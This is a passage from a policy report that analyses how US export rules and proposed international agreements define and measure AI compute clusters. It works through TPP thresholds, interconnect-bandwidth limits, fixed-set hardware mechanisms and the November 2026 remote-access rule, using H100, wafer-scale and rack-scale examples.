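- Together they could perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

"Transitively" means that two machines belong to the same cluster if a chain of fast links joins them, even through other machines. This avoids the difficulty with Google's torus, in which each chip links directly to only six others.

The order did not fix a bit length, which made the threshold elastic. It took twice as many H100s to reach it at 16 bits as at 8:

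10^20 ÷ (989.5 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 H100s

10^20 ÷ (1,979 × 10^12) ≈ 50,500 H100s

An owner who used Nvidia's advertised 8-bit figure, which assumes sparsity, would have reached the threshold with about 25,300.

In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have made this reporting permanent and quarterly. It kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second but excluded sparsity and raised the link test to 300 Gbit/s. It also dropped the condition that all the machines in a cluster be in one data center. BIS had not issued a final rule by 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that the proposal was meant to carry out.

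Raising the link test from 100 to 300 Gbit/s would have made a practical difference because the 200-gigabit cards common in older A100 clusters exceed only the lower figure. The 400-gigabit cards common in H100 clusters exceed both. Neither text specified whether to measure one port, one card or a whole machine. An eight-GPU server with a 200-gigabit card for each GPU has 1,600 Gbit/s in total, so it would fall below the proposed limit if measured by card and above it if measured as a whole machine.

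Cerebras's hardware shows how much the test's result depended on whether bandwidth was counted per port or in total. A WSE-3 exchanges 1.2 Tb/s with the outside, well above both limits. If it does so through twelve 100-gigabit ports, as its predecessor did, no single port carries *more* than 100 Gbit/s, and a cluster of any number of wafers would not have qualified under the per-port count.

### Is a wafer a "set of machines", and is NVLink a network?

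Both texts applied to "a set of machines". A single wafer fits that phrase badly, since it is one processor in one system, with no other machine to connect to transitively. But a WSE-3 performs only about 15.8 quadrillion operations per second at 16 bits, less than a six-thousandth of the threshold. A cluster large enough to reach the threshold would contain thousands of wafers, each clearly a machine in the set, and the computing power of each would count toward the total.

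It is harder to tell whether NVLink counts as "data center networking". A GB200's NVLink connection carries 900 GB/s (7,200 Gbit/s) in each direction, far above either limit. The links run through switches and cables inside a data center, so a reader without a technical background would probably include them. But engineers usually reserve "networking" for the InfiniBand or Ethernet links outside the scale-up domain, and Nvidia advertises the rack as a single GPU, which would make NVLink an internal connection.

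For ordinary GB200 clusters the answer doesn't matter. Their 400-gigabit InfiniBand links join all the racks anyway, and the GPUs count whether the rack is one machine or 18. It matters for a large domain with slow outside links. Google's TPU 8t superpod has 9,600 chips of 12.6 petaflops each at 4 bits:

9,600 × 12.6 × 10^15 ≈ 1.21 × 10^20 operations per second

One superpod, whose chips are joined only by Google's own chip-to-chip links, thus exceeds the threshold by itself. If those links did not count as data center networking and Google connected the machines to the outside at 100 Gbit/s or less, an owner could argue that there was no cluster to report. At 8-bit precision, the superpod would probably fall below 10^20 in any case. The text would have been clearer if it had covered links of any kind above a given speed.

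### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Since November 2023, a Chinese company has needed a license to receive advanced American chips, even at a subsidiary abroad. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026), a law firm's client alert, notes that BIS repeated this in guidance on 31 May 2026. The same company could still rent access to the chips in someone else's data center. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the new rule as closing that loophole and gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company suspected of selling such access to Chinese customers.

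The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It applies to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China, and to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips or servers to a data center if it knows the data center will give these companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. BIS reviews applications case by case.

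The sum therefore measures what restricted customers can use, regardless of the size of the whole data center. An operator with 100,000 H100s that rents 700 of them to a Chinese company is below the threshold, while a much smaller operator that rents 800 to such a company exceeds it.

The rule is less clear about whether separate customers count together. In its introduction to the rule, BIS describes access for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Two unrelated Chinese firms that rented 500 H100s each would have only 7.9 million TPP individually but 15.8 million combined. Adding their totals together better fits the purpose of a limit on data centers, and a cautious operator would do so.

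The rule covers data centers "wherever located" that serve companies based in embargoed countries, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the restrictions as applying to data centers in those countries. The license requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so a data center in the United States that buys its chips domestically seems to fall outside it. Abu Dhabi's G42 used Cerebras wafers in California in this way.

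#### Linked data centers

All the covered chips that restricted customers can use at one site count together, even if no cable connects them. Computing power at different sites counts together only if the data centers are "linked", which Morrison Foerster's summary describes as networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Digital links are enough, and the summary gives no minimum speed.

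Suppose an operator gives one Chinese customer access to 5 million TPP, or about 316 H100s, at each of three sites. If the sites are linked, the total is 15 million TPP and the operator needs a license, but if they are separate, each is well below the threshold. The law firm therefore advises operators to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest.

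A recent product shows how the four rules differ. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a system that joins two data centers 83 kilometers apart over 12 strands of optical fiber and presents them as one logical cluster. The 2022 definition would assess each site separately, because no volume of 41,600 cubic feet could contain both. Executive Order 14110 would also assess them separately. The 2024 proposal would have combined them if the connection ran above 300 Gbit/s, which is likely. The 2026 rule would combine them because of how they work together.

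A functional test like this is harder to evade by adjusting cable speeds, but it may cover too much. Cloud companies commonly balance work and copy data among regions on different continents, over links far too slow to train one model efficiently. The rule will treat more of a large cloud as one machine if such regions count as a "unified whole."

#### Which chips count, and which uses are exempt

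The control covers chips under 3A090, computers under 4A090, and products that fall under other entries but contain such chips (the ".z" items). It does not cover loose stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The natural reading is that the same chips count toward the total.

Other parts of the export regulations have used different methods. In an August 2026 copy of the regulations on the website CustomsMobile, license applicants must add up the TPP of each integrated circuit in a shipment, with no minimum. A separate provision in the same copy limits how much of its AI computing power an approved cloud company may install outside certain countries. That calculation includes only chips that meet or exceed the limits of 3A090.a, the strict tier.

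Whether a rule counts all chips or only controlled ones matters for the hypothetical chips introduced earlier, where a maker could build the same circuits as eight chips of 1,500 TPP or one of 12,000. A thousand of the large chips total exactly 12 million TPP, and one more would exceed the threshold. Eight thousand of the small chips have the same total, but if only controlled chips count, their counted total is zero.

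The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users, because BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. But the same GPUs can train a language model, so the exemption depends on what the customer runs, which nobody can tell from a chip count. If the use later changes, the data center's owner or operator may need a license for chips it already has.

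Apart from the cluster test, the rule requires a license to ship any number of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. These companies must file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The exception does not appear to cover remote access, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still need a license to rent more than 12 million TPP to restricted customers.

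#### The end of the AI diffusion rule

The November rule also formally rescinds the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the diffusion rule sorted countries into three tiers and set a quota of 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 high-end GPUs. All advanced chips exported to a country during a given period counted toward its quota, regardless of where they were located or whether they were connected.

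Morrison Foerster notes that BIS removed most of the diffusion rule's provisions but kept some, including a license exception for chip manufacturing. The formal removal ended 18 months of uncertainty. Since May 2025, companies had known only that BIS would not enforce the rule.

### The thresholds in chips, wafers and racks

For the 12 million threshold the arithmetic is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

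12,000,000 ÷ 253,440 ≈ 47.3 WSE-3 wafers

A GB200 rack has 72 GPUs of 2,500 teraflops each at 16 bits:

72 × 2,500 × 16 = 2,880,000 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 2,880,000 ≈ 4.2 racks

An operator can thus offer restricted customers 47 wafers or four racks without a license. The 48th wafer or the fifth rack would take it over the limit. The table gives the amount of hardware that reaches each threshold:

| Threshold | H100s | WSE-3 wafers | GB200 NVL72 racks |
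|---|---|---|---|
| 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits | 1,493 | about 100 | 35 |
| 10^20 operations per second, at 16 bits | about 101,000 | about 6,300 | 556 |
| 12 million TPP | 758 | 48 | 5 |
| 790 million TPP (country quota) | about 49,900 | about 3,120 | 275 |

The wafer figures are based on estimates of the WSE-3's speed without sparsity. An operator who mistakenly used Cerebras's advertised speed would conclude that it could offer at most six wafers.

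The threshold of Executive Order 14110 and the country quota are almost the same if the order's operations are at 8 bits, since 10^20 operations per second then equal 800 million TPP. The 2026 threshold is far lower. A single Vera Rubin NVL72, at 10.08 million TPP, uses up 84 percent of it. Nvidia's planned Kyber rack with 144 GPU packages would exceed it even if each package were no faster than today's Rubin:

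144 × 140,000 = 20,160,000 TPP

Once a single rack exceeds the threshold, the definition of linked data centers matters only to customers who rent older chips or part of a rack.

DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s have 32.4 million TPP, 2.7 times the limit. The company reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours to train V3. On 757 H100s, which have the same computing power per chip, this would take about 153 days, compared with 57 on DeepSeek's own cluster. The limit would slow such a project without preventing it. It would be a greater obstacle to a laboratory that trains much larger models or needs many experimental runs.

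### Objections to the 2026 rule

One complaint is that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) didn't write the rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This doesn't make the rule's definitions wrong, but defining terms such as "linked data centers" requires experience with measures like TPP, and the government's experience with those is at BIS.

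The government also issued the rule without asking for comments first. Johnson reports that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to do so. SIA (2025), the trade association of American chipmakers, had already objected that the government drew up the diffusion rule without formal consultation, and called that framework "poorly calibrated". Companies can comment on the new rule until 19 January 2027, though it already binds them. Morrison Foerster suggests that industry consider commenting on the threshold and the method of aggregation in particular.

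Lawyers have raised the more basic question of whether BIS has authority over remote access. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a House-passed bill that would give BIS express power over remote access. An opponent could cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power now.

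BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", and its design partly supports that claim. The license covers shipping or transferring a chip, which BIS has long regulated, and the remote customer matters only as part of the chip's end use. Wiley Rein's lawyers accept that the rule does not entirely overturn the old position on cloud computing, although it narrows that position considerably.

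The argument is weaker for chips already in place, because nobody ships anything when an existing customer keeps renting the same GPUs. Morrison Foerster also considers some of the government's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable". Data centers that served restricted customers above the threshold before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". That threat may be enough to make data centers comply, since few can do without new chips.

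Supporters give the loophole more weight than these objections. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the CCP, chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as an important step. He has a point about the old rules, under which a Chinese company needed a license to own a chip in Singapore but not to rent the same chip there.

### Strengths and gaps of a TPP sum

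Adding up TPP across a cluster avoids most of the difficulties with packaging. Tesla's Dojo tile contributes 144,000 TPP whether it counts as one integrated circuit or 25, because each of its dies exceeds the chip threshold by itself. The total also stays the same if GPUs are moved from servers into an NVL72, or if the rack is split in two. The old Adjusted Peak Performance measure for supercomputers had this advantage only for processors on a proprietary network.

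TPP also adjusts for number format, unlike a count of operations. A GB200 rack performs 180 quadrillion operations per second at 16 bits and four times as many at 4 bits, so reaching 10^20 operations per second takes 556 racks at 16 bits but 139 at 4 bits. The rack's TPP is 2.88 million at either bit length. The adjustment works less well for chips that favor one format. Tesla's D1 runs no faster at 8 bits than at 16, so a customer who works at 8 bits gets only half of the summed TPP.

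Memory does not enter the sum at all. The table shows how much memory bandwidth an operator could offer with just under 12 million TPP of different chips:

| Chip | Number below the threshold | Combined memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU | 85 | 1,632 TB/s |
| H100 | 757 | 2,536 TB/s |
| H200 | 757 | 3,634 TB/s |
| H20, if it counts | 5,067 | 20,268 TB/s |
| WSE-3 | 47 | 1,015,200 TB/s |

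The H20 falls below the 3A090 limits, so it may not count toward the total. Even if it does, H20s give a customer eight times the memory bandwidth of the H100s. The wafers have 50 times the bandwidth of the H20s but hold only about 2 TB of data, compared with 60 TB for the H100s. A model with 10 trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fit on the H100s but not on the wafers.

Counting total computing power also ignores how well the chips are connected. In ordinary eight-GPU servers, 757 H100s form 95 separate scale-up domains, while one Vera Rubin NVL72 puts slightly less computing power into a single domain. This makes the rack more useful than its TPP indicates for training a large model or serving one quickly, but makes little difference for running many small models.

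Ignoring links is sound within one site, because an owner can add cables later, but it leaves a loophole between sites. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators and have 55 million TPP in total, with no operator above the threshold and no linked data centers. Training one model across all five sites would be slow, but serving a finished model would not be, since each site can run its own copies and answer its own users. At the published rate of 2,172 tokens per second per H100 for DeepSeek's R1, each site could produce about 1.5 million tokens per second.

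## Proposals to limit how many chips may be tightly linked

The remote-access rule adds up computing power at a site regardless of how well the chips are connected. Several researchers have proposed the opposite approach, in which an owner could have many chips but only small groups of them could exchange data quickly. A draft international agreement of November 2025 combines elements of both approaches. No government has adopted any of these proposals.

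### The fixed set

Kulp and colleagues introduced the "fixed set" proposal in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research institute. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe how it would work in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Each AI chip would belong to a pod and have permission to connect only to the other chips in it. Data would move at full speed inside the pod but very slowly in or out, so an owner couldn't easily combine many pods to train a large model.

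The hardware has to enforce the limit on how many chips a pod can link. A secure component called a root of trust would certify the connections in the pod. The chips would test for unauthorized changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they found any.

O'Gara and colleagues add a more flexible version, the adjustable cap. Each chip gets a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any chip it exchanges data with. It accepts only a limited number of partners, and only a trusted authority, such as a regulator, can change the limit.

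Both versions require the equipment to detect what it is connected to, which is difficult today. A server's central processor can detect its own connections, and a switch can detect only the devices plugged into it. Management software can monitor a whole cluster, but the operator runs it, and each supplier has its own software. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could encrypt everything they send, so that whoever hands out the keys controls how many chips can work together. The H100 already has hardware to encrypt PCIe traffic, but NVLink would probably need its own.

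The H100 also has counters that record its NVLink and PCIe bandwidth. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites RAND's suggestion that a chipmaker could adapt them and add a bandwidth limit set by a license. The paper describes this as the cheapest option but the weakest against a determined adversary, because the counters were meant for debugging.

O'Gara and colleagues leave basic questions open, including how large a pod should be and how slow its outside link should be. They also ask how an owner could replace a broken chip in a fixed set, and how to avoid harming people who use the same network equipment for other work. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook nevertheless lists fixed sets among the possible conditions for exporting AI chips.

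### How slow the outside link would have to be

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a pod of 128 chips. Its outside link would be fast enough for the text that users send and receive, but too slow for the gradients that copies of a model exchange during training. Scher and Thiergart expect this to require only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access for inspectors.

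Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, put numbers on the difference. Their example is DeepSeek's R1, with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients come to 1.34 TB. If each copy of the model sends and receives that much in a ten-second training step, it needs:

2 × 1.34 TB ÷ 10 s ≈ 268 GB/s

For inference, they assume that each GPU produces 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes per token. A group of 72 GPUs then needs:

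72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 1.44 MB/s

Training needs over 100,000 times as much outside bandwidth as inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small prototype with four A100s in two servers. Training sent 2 to 3 GB/s between the servers, while answering text requests took about 10 KB/s. They propose a hard limit of 1 MB/s for this setup.

A larger group would need a higher limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate for 72 GPUs is 44 percent above 1 MB/s, and generating images on the small test system already reached 0.7 MB/s. Loading a model is a bigger problem. At one byte per parameter, R1 would take almost eight days to load into the group at 1 MB/s. They suggest allowing exceptions for rare bursts of data, or loading models through a server that the inspectors trust.

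### Fixed sets of wafers and racks

A limit on the number of chips allows very different amounts of computing power, depending on the chip:

| Group of 128 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| H100s | 128 |
| GB200 GPUs | 323 |
| Rubin GPUs | 1,132 |
| WSE-3 wafers | 2,049 |

The group of wafers has as much computing power as the cluster DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Even a single wafer has the power of 16 H100s, so it would exceed a limit designed to allow an eight-GPU server.

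A regulator also has less to control in a wafer. The fixed set works by checking the links between chips, and a single wafer contains no such links. That leaves its outside link, and the effect of slowing that link depends on whether the group includes the separate memory unit that holds the model's parameters. If the memory unit is outside, GPT-3's 350 GB of parameters must cross the slow link twice in each training step:

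2 × 350 GB ÷ 1 MB/s = 700,000 s ≈ 8 days

The wafer needs only about 199 seconds for that step's arithmetic, so training GPT-3 would be impossible in practice. The owner could still train small models, since Cerebras says the wafer can hold a model of roughly 1 billion parameters. But if the group includes the memory unit, the limit does not slow training on a single wafer.

A group of one wafer would also be too small to run large models, because each wafer has only 44 GB of memory. At one byte per parameter, R1 needs 16 wafers or nine H100s. If the regulator made each group just large enough to run R1, a group of wafers would have the computing power of 256 H100s, 28 times that of a group of H100s.

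A limit of eight or 16 GPUs per group would forbid normal operation of an NVL72, because its switches connect all 72 GPUs. A limit of 128 would not restrict NVLink within the rack but would cut the rack off from other racks. A GB200 rack can normally send 3.6 TB/s out of the rack, 3.6 million times the limit in the prototype.

The rack could still process text requests by itself, but some companies now split each request between GPUs and wafers. A strict fixed set would have to include both for such a system to work as designed.

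### The draft agreement of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI. DeepSeek's V3, trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations, would be over the threshold for the ban.

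The draft requires governments to place every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility, where inspectors can monitor it. A cluster is covered if it has more than 16 H100-equivalents, based on the sum of its chips' TPP. Chips belong to the same networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are physically co-located.
- The total bandwidth between "distinct hosts/chassis" exceeds 25 Gbit/s.
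- They are networked to perform workloads together.

The second condition measures bandwidth between machines, so links inside one server do not count. But meeting one condition is enough for the rule to apply, so an owner cannot avoid it by putting all the fast links inside one cabinet. Executive Order 14110 was narrower because it covered only machines that were in the same data center and connected by fast networking.

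The draft doesn't specify how close co-located chips must be, but one of its examples of a covered cluster is three eight-GPU H100 servers in the same building. Two such servers would have exactly 16 H100s, so they would not exceed the threshold of 16.

Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 H100s partly based on how long training would take. Assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, they calculate that 16 H100s could perform 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years. An unmonitored owner could therefore train small models, but a prohibited training run would take impractically long. Scher and colleagues also argue that governments would struggle to find clusters of fewer than 100 chips, so a lower limit would be even harder to enforce.

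The draft names two of the systems in this report, the GB200 NVL72 and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, as covered clusters. It also names a pod of 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips. All are measured in H100-equivalents rather than in racks or domains:

| System | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One GB200 compute tray | 10 | 0.6 |
| One Vera Rubin compute tray | 35 | 2.2 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 182 | 11 |
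| CloudMatrix 384 | 292 | 18 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 637 | 40 |

On the same assumptions about training, a GB200 rack would reach 10^24 operations in 64 days and a Vera Rubin rack in 18 days. A fixed set the size of a rack would therefore not enforce the draft's training limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that limits on outside links do not prevent training within a group.

Under the draft, owners could keep these racks and run existing models on them under monitoring. However, the draft allows the coalition's technical body to restrict bandwidth "between different chips" to separate permitted inference from prohibited training. Applying this restriction to NVLink would also slow permitted inference, because serving a large model quickly depends on fast links.

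### A single wafer at the threshold

The draft's examples do not include a wafer-scale system, and no published proposal appears to have a separate unit for such chips. A WSE-3 therefore has to be measured like any other chip, which puts it almost exactly at the limit.

The draft rounds the H100's speed at 16 bits to 990 teraflops, so 16 H100s have 15,840. The higher of the two earlier estimates for a WSE-3 without sparsity is also 15,840 teraflops, or 253,440 TPP. This is a coincidence, but it means that rounding decides the result:

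| Speed of one H100 | Limit for 16 | A WSE-3 at 15,840 teraflops |
|---|---|---|
| 990 teraflops, as in the draft | 15,840 | Equal to the limit, not covered |
| 989.5 teraflops, from Nvidia's datasheet | 15,832 | Covered |
| 989 teraflops, rounded down | 15,824 | Covered |

The uncertainty about the wafer's speed is much larger than these differences. Cerebras's advertised 125 petaflops assumes sparsity, which the draft excludes, and estimates of how much it adds vary:

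| Basis for the WSE-3's speed | Teraflops | H100-equivalents | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised speed divided by 10 | 12,500 | 12.6 | No |
| Twice the WSE-2's speed | 15,000 | 15.2 | No |
| Estimate from the number of cores | 15,840 | 16.0 | Depends on rounding |
| Advertised speed, with sparsity | 125,000 | 126 | Yes, but the wrong figure |

The first row uses the factor of 10 that xpu.pub (2024) gives for sparsity, and the second starts from the 7,500 teraflops that TechInsights reports for the WSE-2. A single WSE-3 is probably just outside the definition, but settling this would require Cerebras to publish the chip's speed without sparsity.

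The uncertainty would rarely matter, because two WSE-3s in one building would be covered under any of these estimates, and the newer WSE-3 Turbo is equivalent to about 32 H100s by itself. A lower limit would also settle whether a single WSE-3 is covered. According to a footnote to *Article II* on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 16 is twice the limit that the book called clearly safe. Scher and colleagues also mention eight as a possible future limit, and even the lowest estimate for a WSE-3 is well above that.

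### Training over slow links

Any limit on links between chips works only if training needs fast links. Researchers are developing methods in which groups of chips train separately and rarely exchange results. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) projects modest near-term benefits from fixed sets but questions their long-term value because of such methods. It recommends fixed sets only alongside measures that track or limit total computing.

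Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested one such method, DiLoCo, on their prototype. It cut traffic between the two servers from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the remaining exchanges came in bursts of up to 200 MB/s, far above normal inference traffic, and the monitoring system detected them. The evidence is encouraging but limited, since the test used only four GPUs and an 8-billion-parameter model, and the prototype relied on software that the owner controlled. Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that better methods could bring training below the limit. They also note that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, consists mostly of inference and may not produce the same traffic.

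The draft's original definition of a cluster already covered chips that work together over a slow network, but inspectors might not discover the connection. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore extends the definition to any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model and requires five times as many sites, which would be harder to hide from inspectors and whistleblowers. The estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried.

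The memory test makes no difference for a GB200 rack, which is far above both limits. Futurum Group's *Cerebras CS-3* lists 192 GB of memory for each B200, so the rack's 72 would have almost 11 times the permitted 1,280 GB. The wording of the test matters more for wafers. Cerebras' *The Wafer-Scale Advantage* advertises 880 times as much on-chip memory as an H100, but this comparison omits the H100's 80 GB of stacked memory. The wafer's 44 GB is about half the H100's total and far below the limit.

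A wafer that trains large models also uses an external memory unit, and the smallest one listed for the WSE-3 holds 1.5 TB. If that memory counts, a single CS-3 system is covered regardless of its exact speed. The new definition refers to "accelerator memory", which seems to exclude a separate unit. MIRI's explanation refers to "high-bandwidth memory", which would exclude even the memory on the wafer. Counting the external unit would fit the purpose of the test better, because the unit lets one wafer train a model far larger than its own memory could hold.

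### Ordinary users and redesigned chips

Scher and colleagues respond to the concern about ordinary users mainly by pointing to cost. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. The 25 Gbit/s bandwidth condition also exceeds the speed of internet connections outside data centers. The draft lets owners of small covered clusters move their chips to a monitored data center and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

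This protection will weaken as chips improve. Two Rubin GPUs already exceed 16 H100-equivalents, so a limit that once allowed two full servers now allows only one of the newest GPUs. Raising the limit would conflict with the draft's purpose, because better algorithms also let a given amount of computing power train a more capable model. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for the same capability falls by a factor of three each year. They warn that if this continued, even consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They propose restricting AI research as well, which they acknowledge is controversial. The chip limit therefore depends on this much more intrusive measure to remain useful.

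A strict limit on outside links could also affect other users, such as people who run weather simulations on AI chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test such programs. If a simulation has to exchange a lot of data between servers, a limit designed for chatbots would make it unusable. The draft allows exemptions for safe activities, but inspectors would need a way to confirm what the chips were doing.

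Chipmakers could also redesign their products around a limit. O'Gara and colleagues describe an adjustable cap on either the number of linked chips or the total bandwidth between them. Either limit would favor a maker that puts more computing power on each chip, and a wafer-scale chip is the extreme case. The draft agreement avoids this by adding up TPP, so combining 16 chips into one does not lower the total. It also lets the head of the technical body change the size threshold for a covered cluster immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts thirty days unless the coalition's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, agrees to keep it.
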